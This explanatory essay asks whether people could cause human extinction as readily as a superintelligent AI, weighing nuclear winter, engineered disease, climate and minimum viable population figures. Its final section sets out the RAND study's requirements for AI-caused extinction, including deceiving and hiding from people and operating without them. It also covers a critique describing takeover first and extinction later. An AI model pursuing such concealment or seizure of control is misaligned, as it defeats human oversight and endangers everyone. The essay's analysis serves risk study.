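# Whether people could cause human extinction as readily as a superintelligent AI, and what the historical record shows

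## What is being compared, and what would count as extinction?

Human extinction means the death of every human being, or of so many that the survivors cannot sustain the species. For most of history, the plausible causes were natural. People added to them in the twentieth century, when states built nuclear weapons and biologists learned to alter pathogens. Artificial intelligence more capable than the people who build it is a more recent, hypothetical cause. In 2023, many leading technologists signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

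The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne state the warning in *AI Safety* as follows. A system with superhuman abilities could use them for any goal, some goals might require destroying humanity, and the destruction could be intentional or accidental. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a critical review of the warning, describes two ways this could happen. On the fast route, a superhuman system destroys humanity soon after it appears, through inventions or strategies that people cannot match. On the slow route, AI systems gather power and resources until they control the future, without any single decisive event.

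A common reply is that people could already cause human extinction and have not done so, so a very capable machine adds nothing special to the danger.

### The reply in premise form

Written out in full, the reply needs five premises:

1. People already have the means to kill every human being.
2. A superintelligent system could do no worse than that.
3. People have never caused human extinction, although they have had the means for decades, and the species has survived every other hazard for some 300,000 years.
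4. An outcome that has never occurred over such a record is improbable in the future.
5. What holds for people holds for a superintelligent system with the same means.

Conclusion: a superintelligent system poses no special danger of extinction.

Premises 1 and 2 together amount to the claim that people already have as much destructive capacity as a superintelligent system. Premises 3 and 4 amount to the claim that future extinction is improbable because humans have not gone extinct so far. Premise 5, which usually goes unstated, is that any reassurance from the human record also applies to an agent that has no record.

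Someone can accept either claim and reject the other. A reader who doubts that any existing weapon could reach everyone will reject premise 1 but may still find the long record reassuring. Another may think an engineered disease could reach everyone and consider a few decades too short a test. The claims are also connected, because the record can show restraint only for the years when people had the means to cause extinction. For earlier millennia, it shows that the species survived natural hazards.

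Published versions tend to be much shorter. One critic of AI forecasts said that the base rate for human extinction is zero. The critic acknowledged that the past is a limited guide to the future, but still concluded that any estimate of the threat from technology should start from zero. That covers premises 3 and 4 but leaves out capacity.

### Extinction, catastrophe and loss of control

A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors who can recover. A war that killed half of all people would be the worst event in recorded history, but it would still be a global catastrophe in this sense. Writers on the subject often use a wider term, existential threat, which means anything that could cause human extinction or the irreversible decline of civilisation, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Such a decline could leave billions of people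 alive, so an argument about existential threats may have little bearing on extinction.

A superintelligent system is a hypothetical AI that outperforms the best people at nearly every cognitive task, including strategy, science and persuasion. Sceptics writing in Noema magazine adopt almost the same definition for the sake of argument, so both sides are discussing much the same kind of system.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems. It would not necessarily cause extinction, because AI systems that people can't control might leave them alive. Extinction could also happen without loss of control, if a government ordered an obedient AI system to design a weapon and then used the weapon.

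### Capacity, motive and probability

Capacity is what an agent could bring about if it tried. Motive is what the agent wants. Probability is how likely the event is, all things considered. A locksmith has the capacity to break into most of the houses in a street, but the neighbours sleep soundly because they think the locksmith doesn't want to. A burglar with no tools has the motive but lacks the capacity.

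For harm that an agent causes, the three fit together roughly like this:

P(extinction) = P(the agent has the capacity) × P(it acts, given the capacity) × P(the act succeeds, given that it acts)

The middle term includes acts done for some other purpose that would kill everyone as a side effect, so it can be high even for an agent that doesn't want anyone to die. Two agents with equal capacity can differ by any factor in the middle term, so they may not be equally likely to cause extinction. A low probability may result from weak means or weak motives, and it is impossible to tell which from the probability alone.

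The capacity to cause extinction has several parts. In *Scientific American*, a researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, lists four requirements that an AI would have to meet to cause extinction. Among them are control over key physical systems such as nuclear launch or chemical manufacturing, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it is doing, and the ability to keep operating once no people remain to support it. The sceptical essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is about whether forecasts of the probability of AI extinction deserve any weight in government decisions. Neither piece rebuts the other, because they address different terms of the product.

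The word "people" in premise 1 also needs defining, because it may refer to one person, one state, or all states acting together. The world's arsenals belong to governments that aim them at one another, and no single decision-maker commands them all. So no actual agent has the capacity that humanity would have if everyone cooperated in destroying it.

### The survivor arithmetic

About 8.2 billion people are alive, so even an extreme death rate would leave many survivors. If a disaster killed 99.9% of people, about 8.2 million would be left.

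| Share killed | Survivors out of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 billion |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99995% | 4,100 |
| 99.999999% | 82 |

The same formula gives the threshold for extinction. If M survivors are enough to restart the species, a disaster has to kill more than 1 − M/N of humanity. If M is a few thousand, that is roughly 99.99995%. A disaster that had already killed 99.99% would still have to kill 995 of every 1,000 survivors, who would probably be the hardest people to reach.

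### How few people could restart the species?

Conservation biologists call the number M a minimum viable population. *Minimum viable populations* (Flather, Hayward and colleagues, 2011) traces the concept to a 1981 paper by the ecologist Shaffer, who defined it as the smallest isolated population with a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years despite natural catastrophes and random variation in births, deaths, environment and genes. Shaffer chose the 99% and the 1,000 years "tentatively and arbitrarily", and later researchers more often used a 5% risk of extinction over 50 to 100 years. *Implications of the prevalence and magnitude of sustained declines* (Green, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) refers to a small but stable population with an "acceptably low" risk of extinction over a stated period. What counts as acceptable is a value judgement, and the size of M depends on it.

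Researchers usually estimate a species' birth and death rates and how much these vary, then simulate a population over time, many times, with random good and bad years. They repeat this with different starting sizes until they find the smallest starting population that survives in, say, 95% of the runs.

*Minimum viable population size* (Traill, Bradshaw and Brook, 2007) compiles thirty years of such estimates for 212 species. The original studies used different risks and time spans, so Traill and colleagues converted their estimates to a common standard, a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations (about a thousand years for people), with inbreeding and random catastrophes included. The median minimum viable population was 4,169 individuals, with a 95% confidence interval of 3,577 to 5,129, and for mammals alone it was 3,876. This is a respectable source for "a few thousand". But Traill and colleagues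 found little support for predicting a species' figure from traits such as body weight, generation length or fecundity. They concluded that the number depends on context and that there is no shortcut for estimating it.

Other work by the same group turned the median into a general rule of 5,000 adults, and Flather and colleagues argued that the uncertainty was much larger. They recalculated the error margins for a related set of 102 vertebrate species and got bounds of 425 and 54,712 individuals. Estimates for a single species could vary almost as widely. Nine studies of the grizzly bear gave standardised figures between 395 and 44,259, and the figures for the mountain gorilla, a much closer relative of ours, ranged from 630 to 11,919. Flather and colleagues rejected any universal threshold, though they too suspected that long-term survival takes thousands of individuals, spread over several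 populations. Defenders of the rule pointed to this in *Not magic, but necessary* (2011) and replied that the critique had essentially ended in agreement with them.

Genetics provides a second way to estimate the number. Under an old rule of thumb, a population needs an effective size of 50 to avoid inbreeding in the short run and 500 to keep enough variety for later adaptation. Effective size is the number of individuals who contribute genetically, and according to *We're sorry, but 50/500 is still too few* (2014), it averages a tenth to a fifth of the individuals present. An article in The Conversation applies this ratio to people after an imagined apocalypse, where an effective size of 50 would require 250 to 500 survivors and an effective size of 500 would require 2,500 to 5,000. Flather and colleagues object that these are targets for genetic diversity and have little direct connection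 to the risk of dying out.

Estimates for humans in particular differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The lowest comes from Marin and Beluffi (2018), who simulated a 6,300-year space voyage in *Computing the Minimal Crew*. A crew of 98 always survived, while 25 breeding couples died out in about half the runs. The simulated crew lived under yearly population reviews, limits on offspring and rules about who could have children with whom, all of which would be hard to maintain after a disaster. Marin nonetheless told Euronews (2018) that 98 survivors of a global catastrophe could carry enough genetic diversity to rebuild the population. The same report cites the anthropologist Cameron Smith, who reached 14,000 for a similar voyage and objected that a purely genetic minimum ignores real-world concerns. Bradshaw et al. (2019) modelled an actual case, the first peopling of Sahul, the landmass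 that once joined Australia and New Guinea. Their model required 1,300 to 1,550 founders to keep the chance of near-extinction at or below about 10%. Groups of at least 130, arriving over some 700 to 900 years, would also have sufficed.

The dispute over the minimum number of survivors changes very little about the share of humanity a disaster would have to kill. If the minimum is 98, the disaster must kill 99.9999988% of humanity, and if it is 14,000, the disaster must kill 99.9998%. Even the largest of the animal figures, 54,712, puts the threshold above 99.999%.

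Two assumptions behind these numbers matter more. The first is that the survivors form a single isolated population, as in Shaffer's definition, whereas survivors of a global disaster would be scattered. If 4,100 people were spread evenly over the Earth's land, each would have an area about the size of Taiwan, and most would never meet. A world total of a few thousand could therefore be too few unless enough of them lived close together. The second assumption is that the killing has stopped. Traill and colleagues describe the minimum as a measure for populations that have shrunk and then stabilised, and Flather and colleagues add that size hardly matters while a rapid decline continues. They mention the passenger pigeon, which numbered 3 to 5 billion in nineteenth-century North America but still died out. The threshold of 99.99995% therefore fits a disaster that ends. No starting number guarantees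 survival if the cause persists or an agent keeps looking for survivors.

### The vocabulary of chance

The claim about the historical record uses the idea of a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases. If 12 of the last 100 morning trains ran late, the base rate of lateness is 12%.

A reference class is the set of cases chosen as comparable. An insurer pricing a policy for a 19-year-old will get one accident rate by looking at all drivers and another by looking only at drivers under 21. To show that a base rate proves little until someone has defended the choice of class, a commenter on an essay by Richard Hanania counted about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent human species succeeded an earlier one. The commenter asserted that the newcomer wiped out its predecessor each time, which gives a base rate for extinction of about 100%. Participants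 in the online forum LessWrong call the exchange of rival classes "reference class tennis".

A hazard rate is the chance of an event per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. A boiler that has run for fifteen years without a fault has some chance of failing this winter, and that chance is probably higher than it was in the boiler's second year.

A prior is the probability someone gives to a hypothesis before considering the evidence in question. In a town where it rains on one night in four, a resident who has not yet looked outside in the morning should put the chance that it rained overnight at 25%.

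Likelihood, in the statistical sense, is how probable the evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. Suppose the resident now sees a wet street. Rain would certainly have wet it, so the likelihood under rain is 1. On dry nights the street cleaners wet it one time in five, so the likelihood under no rain is 0.2. The evidence therefore favours rain by five to one. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 3 by five gives 5 to 3, which raises the probability of rain from 25% to about 63%. The remaining 37% is the probability that it didn't rain and the cleaners wet the street.

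The evidence in the reply to AI warnings is a record without extinctions. Premise 4 depends on how probable that record would be if the yearly danger were high, compared with if it were low.

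## Could people kill everyone with the weapons that exist today?

Premise 1 of the reply is that people already have the means to kill everyone. Most people who say so mean nuclear weapons. Engineered disease is the other serious candidate, and climate change comes up often enough to need an answer.

### Warheads, blast and fallout

Nine states held about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, and 4,012 were already on missiles or with aircraft. Russia and the United States own around 83% of the usable stockpile. The world total has fallen from a peak above 70,000 in the 1980s, but the usable stockpile has begun to grow again and is roughly 130 warheads larger than a year earlier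 (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026).

The explosions alone could not kill everyone. If each warhead killed every person within ten kilometres, which is a generous assumption, it would cover about 314 square kilometres. All 12,187 warheads together would cover about 3.8 million square kilometres, or 2.6% of the Earth's land. An attack on the most densely populated cities could still kill an enormous number of people, but more than 97% of the land, and everyone living there, would be outside the blasts.

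Fallout extends the area of harm. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, describes intensely radioactive debris that comes down near the explosion within a day, and finer particles that travel around the world and last longer. The review gives no death toll for either, because Congress left fallout out of its task. Soil and water near the targets would be the most contaminated. The radiation weakens quickly. By a common rule of thumb, the dose rate drops tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so after two days it is about a hundredth of what it was after one hour. People far from the targets would face a somewhat higher risk of cancer, but they wouldn't receive a fatal dose.

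### From soot to famine

The fires from a nuclear war could kill far more people than the explosions. A nuclear explosion over a city starts many fires at once, and these can merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and drives hot smoke upwards. Smoke that stays in the lower atmosphere comes down within days or weeks, much of it with the rain. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years and block sunlight that would otherwise warm the ground. The soot absorbs this sunlight, heats up and rises higher. Scientists saw this happen on a small scale after forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020, when smoke travelled around the world and lasted for months. Those fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot. Estimates for a war between Russia and the United States and its allies run to 150 million tonnes or more, which is 7,500 times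 as much.

In 2022, a team of climate, crop and fisheries modellers produced the main estimate of the resulting famine. They ran a global climate model with six amounts of soot, between 5 and 150 teragrams, to estimate temperature, rainfall and sunlight for the following 15 years. They then used a crop model to estimate how this weather would affect harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and a fisheries model to estimate the wild catch at sea. Finally, they calculated how many people the remaining food could support in each country.

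In the 150-teragram case, the air over the world's cropland cools by as much as 14.8 °C within two years. For comparison, the global average at the height of the last Ice Age was about 5 °C below today's. Crop calories drop by around 90% in the third and fourth years. Fish stocks decline less, but the world's crops weigh 24 times as much as its wild catch, so fish can't make up the loss. Even the 5-teragram war cuts crop calories by 7%, a larger shortfall than any since records began in 1961.

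| Soot (teragrams) | Warheads on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Share of 6.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
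| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last row describes an all-out war involving the United States, Russia, China and several allies. The table uses the population of 2010, the latest year with complete food data.

These figures rest on strong assumptions. International food trade stops, and people eat all stored food in the first year. Half of the grain usually fed to livestock goes to people instead. Each country then rations its food to save as many people as possible. Some people get 1,911 calories a day, and the rest, counted as "people without food", get nothing.

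Some of the modelling choices probably raise the estimated death toll. The largest war uses 4,400 warheads, all on cities, which is more than the total now on missiles or with aircraft. The National Academies committee's largest scenario uses 2,000, and the committee thought states were more likely to use about half of their arsenals than all of them. The modellers also assumed that farmers would not switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses, and they left out emergency foods such as seaweed and mushrooms. Other omissions lower the estimate. The crop model leaves out killing frosts, the loss of pollinators, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser. The count also stops after two years, before the worst harvests, so some of the people still alive at that point could die later.

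Another omission is the increase in ultraviolet light at the ground, which happens because soot in the stratosphere destroys ozone. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses existing simulations of the 5- and 150-teragram wars to estimate additional skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia. Skin cancer mostly kills people after they have had children, so these deaths would do little to stop a population from replacing itself.

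Direct deaths from the largest war and deaths from famine total 5.7 billion out of 6.7 billion people, leaving about a billion survivors. For extinction, other causes would have to kill all but about four in every million of them.

### Where food would still grow

The losses differ greatly by region. In the 150-teragram case, available calories drop by about 99% in the United States, Russia and China. India loses 67%, so with perfect rationing it could still feed hundreds of millions of people. Australia fares best. Once trade stops, wheat supplies almost half of its calories, and in the model its spring wheat yields fall only slightly or even rise, because the cooler temperatures suit the crop. New Zealand also does better than most. Australia's roughly 27 million people are more than 6,000 times the median minimum viable population that Traill and colleagues found for animals.

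This result rests on one crop in one model, and the modellers expected refugees to arrive from Asia and elsewhere. But other work points to the same places. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 152 documents on how different regions would cope with nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, pandemics and continent-wide power loss. Australia showed resilience to the widest range of disasters, but no place showed resilience to all of them, and even Australia would need continued trade and international cooperation. The country findings partly reflect how often the literature mentions each country, and Jehn and colleagues call them illustrative. They are good evidence that isolation and a food surplus help, but weaker evidence about any one country.

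### How much soot would rise?

The famine depends on soot rising too high for rain to wash it out, and scientists disagree about how much would. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war in which India and Pakistan each detonate fifty 15-kiloton weapons. Earlier studies of the same war had started with the soot already high in the atmosphere, but this one also modelled the fires. The simulated fires produced 3.7 teragrams of soot, not far short of the 5 usually assumed, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain could remove it. The cooling was slight, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

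They also ran a test with 5 teragrams of soot placed 9 to 13 kilometres up, and got much the same climate as the earlier studies. So the two sides largely agree about the effects of soot at high altitude. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares the two groups' work, likewise traces the disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

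According to *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos laboratory's response, Alan Robock of Rutgers University, one of the famine modellers, and his colleagues criticised the laboratory's fire simulation. They objected that the simulated city held too little fuel, that the wind was too strong, that the simulation was too short, and that it left out the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses into cloud. The Los Alamos team ran new simulations with a range of fuel loads and answered that their surface wind of 2.4 metres per second was slow enough for a firestorm. They accepted that there was more work to do on condensation.

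Condensation may be the most important of the four, because it gives a plume extra lift. In later simulations, soot rose far higher in moist air than in dry air, and a relative humidity of about 50% was enough for it to reach the stratosphere. Most of the world is at least that humid for most of the year. This weakens the Los Alamos result, but only for cities where a firestorm forms. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) used another model and reached an intermediate result, with soot from a regional war affecting the climate for about four years instead of the 8 to 15 found in earlier simulations.

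Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that university and civilian scientists have generally predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. He suspects that institutional interests play a part, since a first strike makes little sense if the smoke would starve the country that launched it. Those interests may explain who studies what, but they aren't evidence about how high the smoke would rise. The National Academies committee did not choose a side. It found that nobody has good data on how much there is to burn in modern cities or how much soot it would give off, and it recommended that modellers run the same scenarios and compare results. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

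The dispute over soot matters less for extinction than it might seem, because even the model with a high soot estimate leaves about a billion people alive. If a low estimate is right, many or most of the people who die of famine in that model would survive.

### Could all-out war still end the species?

Some authors write as if existing weapons could kill everyone. The overview *The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment* describes nuclear weapons as "an existential threat to humankind", citing the size of the arsenals, the danger of accidental launch and the risk of widespread famine. These are reasons to fear a global catastrophe, but they don't explain how the last survivors would die.

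A better argument for extinction starts with the effects that the models leave out. According to the National Academies committee, temperatures could stay low for decades after the smoke clears, because the oceans respond slowly. The committee also raises the possibility of long-lasting ice-age conditions, since more snow and ice would reflect more sunlight. Radioactive contamination, ozone loss and the breakdown of trade would add to the harm. The committee stresses that uncertainty builds up at every step from the first explosion to the effects on society, so no one can confidently estimate the worst case.

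People survived the last Ice Age with stone tools, and the tropics stayed habitable. They also had many generations to adapt, whereas a nuclear winter would arrive within weeks. Its speed would kill a great many people, but it is hard to see why it would kill everyone when some countries could still grow food. Researchers who have surveyed the causes of extinction tend to think that nuclear war is unlikely to end the species directly. They worry more that it would leave humanity too weak to deal with later threats.

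### Disease

Unlike a bomb, a disease spreads by itself, so a small outbreak can grow very large. Past epidemics give a rough idea of how many people a disease can kill. The 1918 pandemic killed between 1% and 5% of the world's people, and the Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century. The worst epidemics on a continental scale followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas, and by one estimate they killed about 90% of the indigenous population. A disease that killed the same share of people worldwide today would leave about 820 million survivors.

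The share of humanity that a disease kills is the share who catch it multiplied by the share of those infected who die. Because neither can exceed 100%, both would have to be above the extinction threshold of roughly 99.99995%. Even a disease that killed everyone it infected would fall far short of that threshold if one person in ten thousand never caught it.

Epidemics also tend to run short of people to infect. They grow only while each case passes the disease to more than one other person on average, and that number falls as people die, flee or stay at home. Island populations can close their borders. Jehn and colleagues report that during the Covid-19 pandemic, the more democratic island nations controlled their borders more effectively and had fewer deaths. Isolation protects people only if they learn of the danger in time, but some groups have little contact with outsiders even in ordinary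 years. Researchers have not yet described a plausible way for a natural pandemic to cause extinction by itself, although one could contribute alongside other disasters.

Disease contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. This is mildly reassuring, both because the share is low and because other pressures seem to have been at work too. Many of the species that died out lived on one island or in one small area, where a single outbreak could reach every individual. Humans, by contrast, live on every continent and can work out what is killing them.

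These reassurances are weaker for an engineered pathogen. Natural diseases don't evolve in order to kill everyone, but people could alter a pathogen with that aim. An international treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, bans such weapons, but leading states have run large programmes in the past, and advances in biology are lowering the cost and skill required. The researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered the likelihood of full extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low", without ruling it out. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the coming century. These assessments differ partly because an existential catastrophe can leave survivors, and partly because so little can be tested. There is no public evidence that any state or group has a pathogen capable of causing extinction, but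 a secret programme would not leave such evidence.

In 2024, a group of leading biologists warned that a mirror bacterium could be worse than an ordinary pathogen. Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. The biologists argued that it would probably resist the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check and get past the immune systems of people, animals and plants. They called for a halt to research aimed at creating one.

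If they are right, mirror life would remove the main protections that isolated survivors have against an epidemic. A bacterium that can live in soil or water could reach an island without a chain of human cases, and it would persist as the human population shrank. It could also attack crops and livestock. Because the danger would persist, survivors could still die out even if they outnumbered the usual estimates of a minimum viable population. The prediction is an inference from how immune systems and predators recognise ordinary molecules, and nobody could test it fully without creating the organism. Mirror bacteria are also not among the weapons that exist today, so they are not evidence that premise 1 is already true, though they could one day make it true.

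### Climate change and deliberate damage to the environment

According to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a doubling of carbon dioxide would probably warm the Earth by 2.5 to 4 °C. That much warming would bring more famine, drought and disease but leave large parts of the planet habitable. Ord and his fellow philosopher William MacAskill consider direct extinction from climate change very unlikely. Other researchers reply that the worst cases remain "dangerously unexplored". In one model, a common type of low cloud breaks up when carbon dioxide reaches about three times today's level, which adds another 8 °C, though the modellers warned of substantial uncertainty. Even with that much warming, survivors could move towards the poles, and the change would take decades.

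The loss of other species could also harm human societies, which depend on ecosystems for food and clean water. But researchers who reviewed the evidence in 2018 doubted that it threatens the human species unless something like 90% of biodiversity disappears. Some industrial chemicals may reduce fertility, which could in principle cause extinction without killing anyone. So far, the evidence on these chemicals justifies little more than further research.

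These are side effects of other activities. Deliberate damage could in theory go further, and the RAND study of AI and extinction includes malicious geoengineering among its scenarios. But no state has an arsenal for altering the climate. Anyone who wanted one would have to build an industry and keep it running for years while others tried to stop it.

### Could collapse finish off the survivors?

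A disaster that left a billion people alive might still end the species if their societies collapsed and never recovered, but the population would have to keep shrinking for centuries. At 1% a year, a billion survivors would take about 1,230 years to fall to the animal median of 4,169. At 5% a year, they would take about 240 years. Deaths would have to exceed births in every region throughout that time, even as the soot cleared, harvests returned and each person had more land. If the population grew by 1% a year instead, one million people would become 8.2 billion in about 900 years.

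Losing technology wouldn't be enough to cause such a decline. People lived without farming for most of their history, and without industry for nearly all of it. The survivors would have advantages over their ancestors, such as books, domesticated plants and large amounts of metal already above ground. But few of them would know how to live without fuel and fertiliser, and the deposits of coal and oil that were easiest to extract are gone. These problems might delay or prevent a return to industrial society, but people could survive without one.

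History has no example of a worldwide collapse, so the evidence comes from smaller ones. The indigenous peoples of the Americas lost most of their population and now number in the tens of millions. Jehn and colleagues cite studies of the sudden cooling between about 536 and 556, which historians use as a rough stand-in for a nuclear winter. In those studies, societies with broad political participation and decentralised decision-making coped better. But in these cases the rest of the world was still there, and the sixth-century cooling was far milder than that in the 150-teragram model. The cases show that large losses don't automatically lead to further decline, but they don't prove that recovery is certain.

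Collapse becomes more dangerous when a second disaster arrives before people have recovered from the first. A population with no hospitals and little stored food would be less able to survive a pandemic or a large volcanic eruption. The features that protect a region can also conflict. Jehn and colleagues found that isolation helps against many disasters, but an isolated country may depend on imports for fuel, medicine and spare parts. A single war could also involve both engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Nobody has modelled such combinations well enough to put an upper limit on the harm they could do.

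### A verdict for each means

| Means | Enough to cause extinction? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear blast and fallout | Insufficient | Most of the Earth's land lies outside the reach of any attack |
| Nuclear winter | Insufficient on current models | About a billion people remain after two years, though a long ice age is a possibility that no one has quantified |
| Natural pandemic | Insufficient | Some groups escape infection and some patients recover |
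| Engineered pathogen | Unknown | No public evidence shows that one exists, and no test could safely settle what it would do |
| Mirror bacteria | Unknown | The argument is serious, but the organism does not exist |
| Climate change and environmental damage | Insufficient at the warming now expected | Large areas stay habitable, and people have decades to move |
| Collapse after a disaster | Insufficient alone, unknown in combination | The decline would have to continue everywhere for centuries |

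No means that people are known to have could kill everyone, so premise 1 is unproven. Nuclear arsenals are among the weaker grounds for believing it, although they are the ones most people cite. Biological weapons are stronger grounds, but mainly as a future threat. If people have never had the means to kill everyone, humanity's survival since 1945 is not evidence of restraint.

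## What would a superintelligent system have that people lack?

The reply's second premise is that a superintelligent system could do no more harm than people could. Since no such system exists, researchers can only work out what it would take to kill everyone, then ask whether people or such a system could do it more easily. The most detailed public analysis of this kind is a study by RAND.

### The RAND study

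RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explained in Scientific American that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and spread out, and then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong.

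The team chose three technologies that people often name as threats to the species: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. For each one, they worked out what an AI would have to do to kill every human being. A global catastrophe or the collapse of society didn't count. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes RAND's report at length, the team considered three ways that AI might lead to nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could take over the systems without permission. The team took these dangers seriously but found no plausible path from any of them to extinction, for much the same reasons as in the previous section. Even if an AI aimed every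 warhead at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

The finding on pathogens was less definite. The report's team could not tell whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out. Vermeer's article goes a little further and calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. In both, the main obstacle is that some communities would cut themselves off. An AI would have to reach them after most of the people who ran its power stations and data centres had died.

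Changing the climate came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide alone would not be enough, but industry can make far more powerful greenhouse gases that stay in the air for centuries, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. The amount needed is less than the mass of plastic people make each year. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear what AI would contribute. People could in principle do the same without AI, which gives some support to premise 1, the claim that people already have the means to kill everyone. The support is limited because they would first have to build and hide an enormous industry.

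From the three cases, the team drew four requirements for an AI to cause extinction:

- **Aim:** it must have extinction as an objective.
- **Physical control:** it must control the systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- **Persuasion and concealment:** it must get people to help and hide what it is doing for long enough to succeed.
- **Operation without people:** it must keep working once society has collapsed, because killing the last survivors would take further action.

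Vermeer concluded that an AI without all four would fail. He also thought it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps without intending to.

The report mentions that an attacker could combine several methods, so that no single one would have to kill nearly everyone. Three successive disasters that each killed 99% of the remaining people would leave about 8,200, roughly twice the median minimum viable population for animals. There might be more survivors in practice, because people isolated enough to survive one disaster would often be isolated enough to survive the next. An attacker who could search for survivors would kill more of them than untargeted disasters would, which is why the study emphasizes what happens after the collapse.

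Vermeer summed up the work by saying it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone. That describes the obstacles fairly, but the team ruled out extinction from only one of the three technologies, left another open, and found that the third could, in principle, cause it. The original hypothesis still holds largely because it contains the word "conclusively". Any scenario about a hypothetical system will have some doubtful step, so hardly any could be conclusive.

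### Control first, killing later

A month after the study came out, a group that works on existential risk published a critique. One of its two main objections was that the RAND team had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three technologies. People who try to list the methods of something much cleverer than themselves will probably miss some.

The other objection was that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later. Conquerors usually kill only enough people to end resistance and then rule the rest. Once an AI had done the same and people had lost control for good, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The critics cited the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, with some 9 million inhabitants, then surrendered. By this count, conquest took the deaths of about 0.01%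 of the population, compared with more than 99.999% for extinction.

The Dutch surrender is a weaker example than the ratio suggests. German troops had already been fighting in the Netherlands for four days, and Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht next. In 1940 and 1941, German bombing killed more than 40,000 civilians in Britain, a share of the population about six or seven times as large, and Britain did not surrender. The Dutch also had reason to think that most of them would live if they surrendered. People who knew that the victor meant to kill them all would have nothing to gain by surrendering, so an AI with that aim would have to hide it. Allied armies also freed the Netherlands within five years. An AI that controlled the whole world would face no outside force, but it would first have had to defeat every country.

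The years after the surrender support the critics better than the surrender itself does. Under the occupation, the Germans and their helpers murdered roughly three-quarters of the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands. Their control of the police, the population registers and the railways made killing on that scale much easier, although it still depended on the work of a great many people.

Some readers of the critique replied that it named no concrete method. They argued that a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, so anyone who thinks the RAND team missed one should say what it is. A beginner can predict a loss to a chess grandmaster without predicting the moves, but that prediction rests on thousands of earlier games with fixed rules. Nobody has such a record for a conflict between humanity and a superintelligent system. A method may exist even if nobody has named it, but without one to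 examine, people can only guess at the size of the danger.

Another reply was that the critique changed the question, since RAND had asked about extinction and the critics answered about loss of control. This is only partly fair. If loss of control makes extinction easier, then it belongs in a study of how extinction could happen:

P(extinction after takeover) = P(AI takes control) × P(extinction, given that it has control)

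The critics made a reasonable case that the first step requires few deaths. They said much less about the second factor, which could be small if the system had some use for people or didn't mind them.

Taking control first would also loosen three of RAND's four requirements. A system in control of the world would already have the physical systems it needed, and it would no longer have to hide. It might not even need to aim for extinction. The RAND team argued that nobody could heat the planet to lethal temperatures by accident, because they would have to conceal the work from people who would otherwise stop it. Once nobody could stop it, a system could make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of its own industry. It would still need to be able to operate without people.

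### How people and a superintelligent system compare

| Requirement | People | A superintelligent system |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Some individuals may want extinction, but they would struggle to recruit enough others | Unknown, but copies of one system could share whatever aim it had |
| Physical control | Rival governments and companies each hold a part | None to begin with, so it would have to gain control through hacking, persuasion or authority that people hand over |
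| Persuasion and concealment | A large plot needs many members, and any of them might reveal it | Copies could replace many human accomplices, but it would need people for physical work until it had robots |
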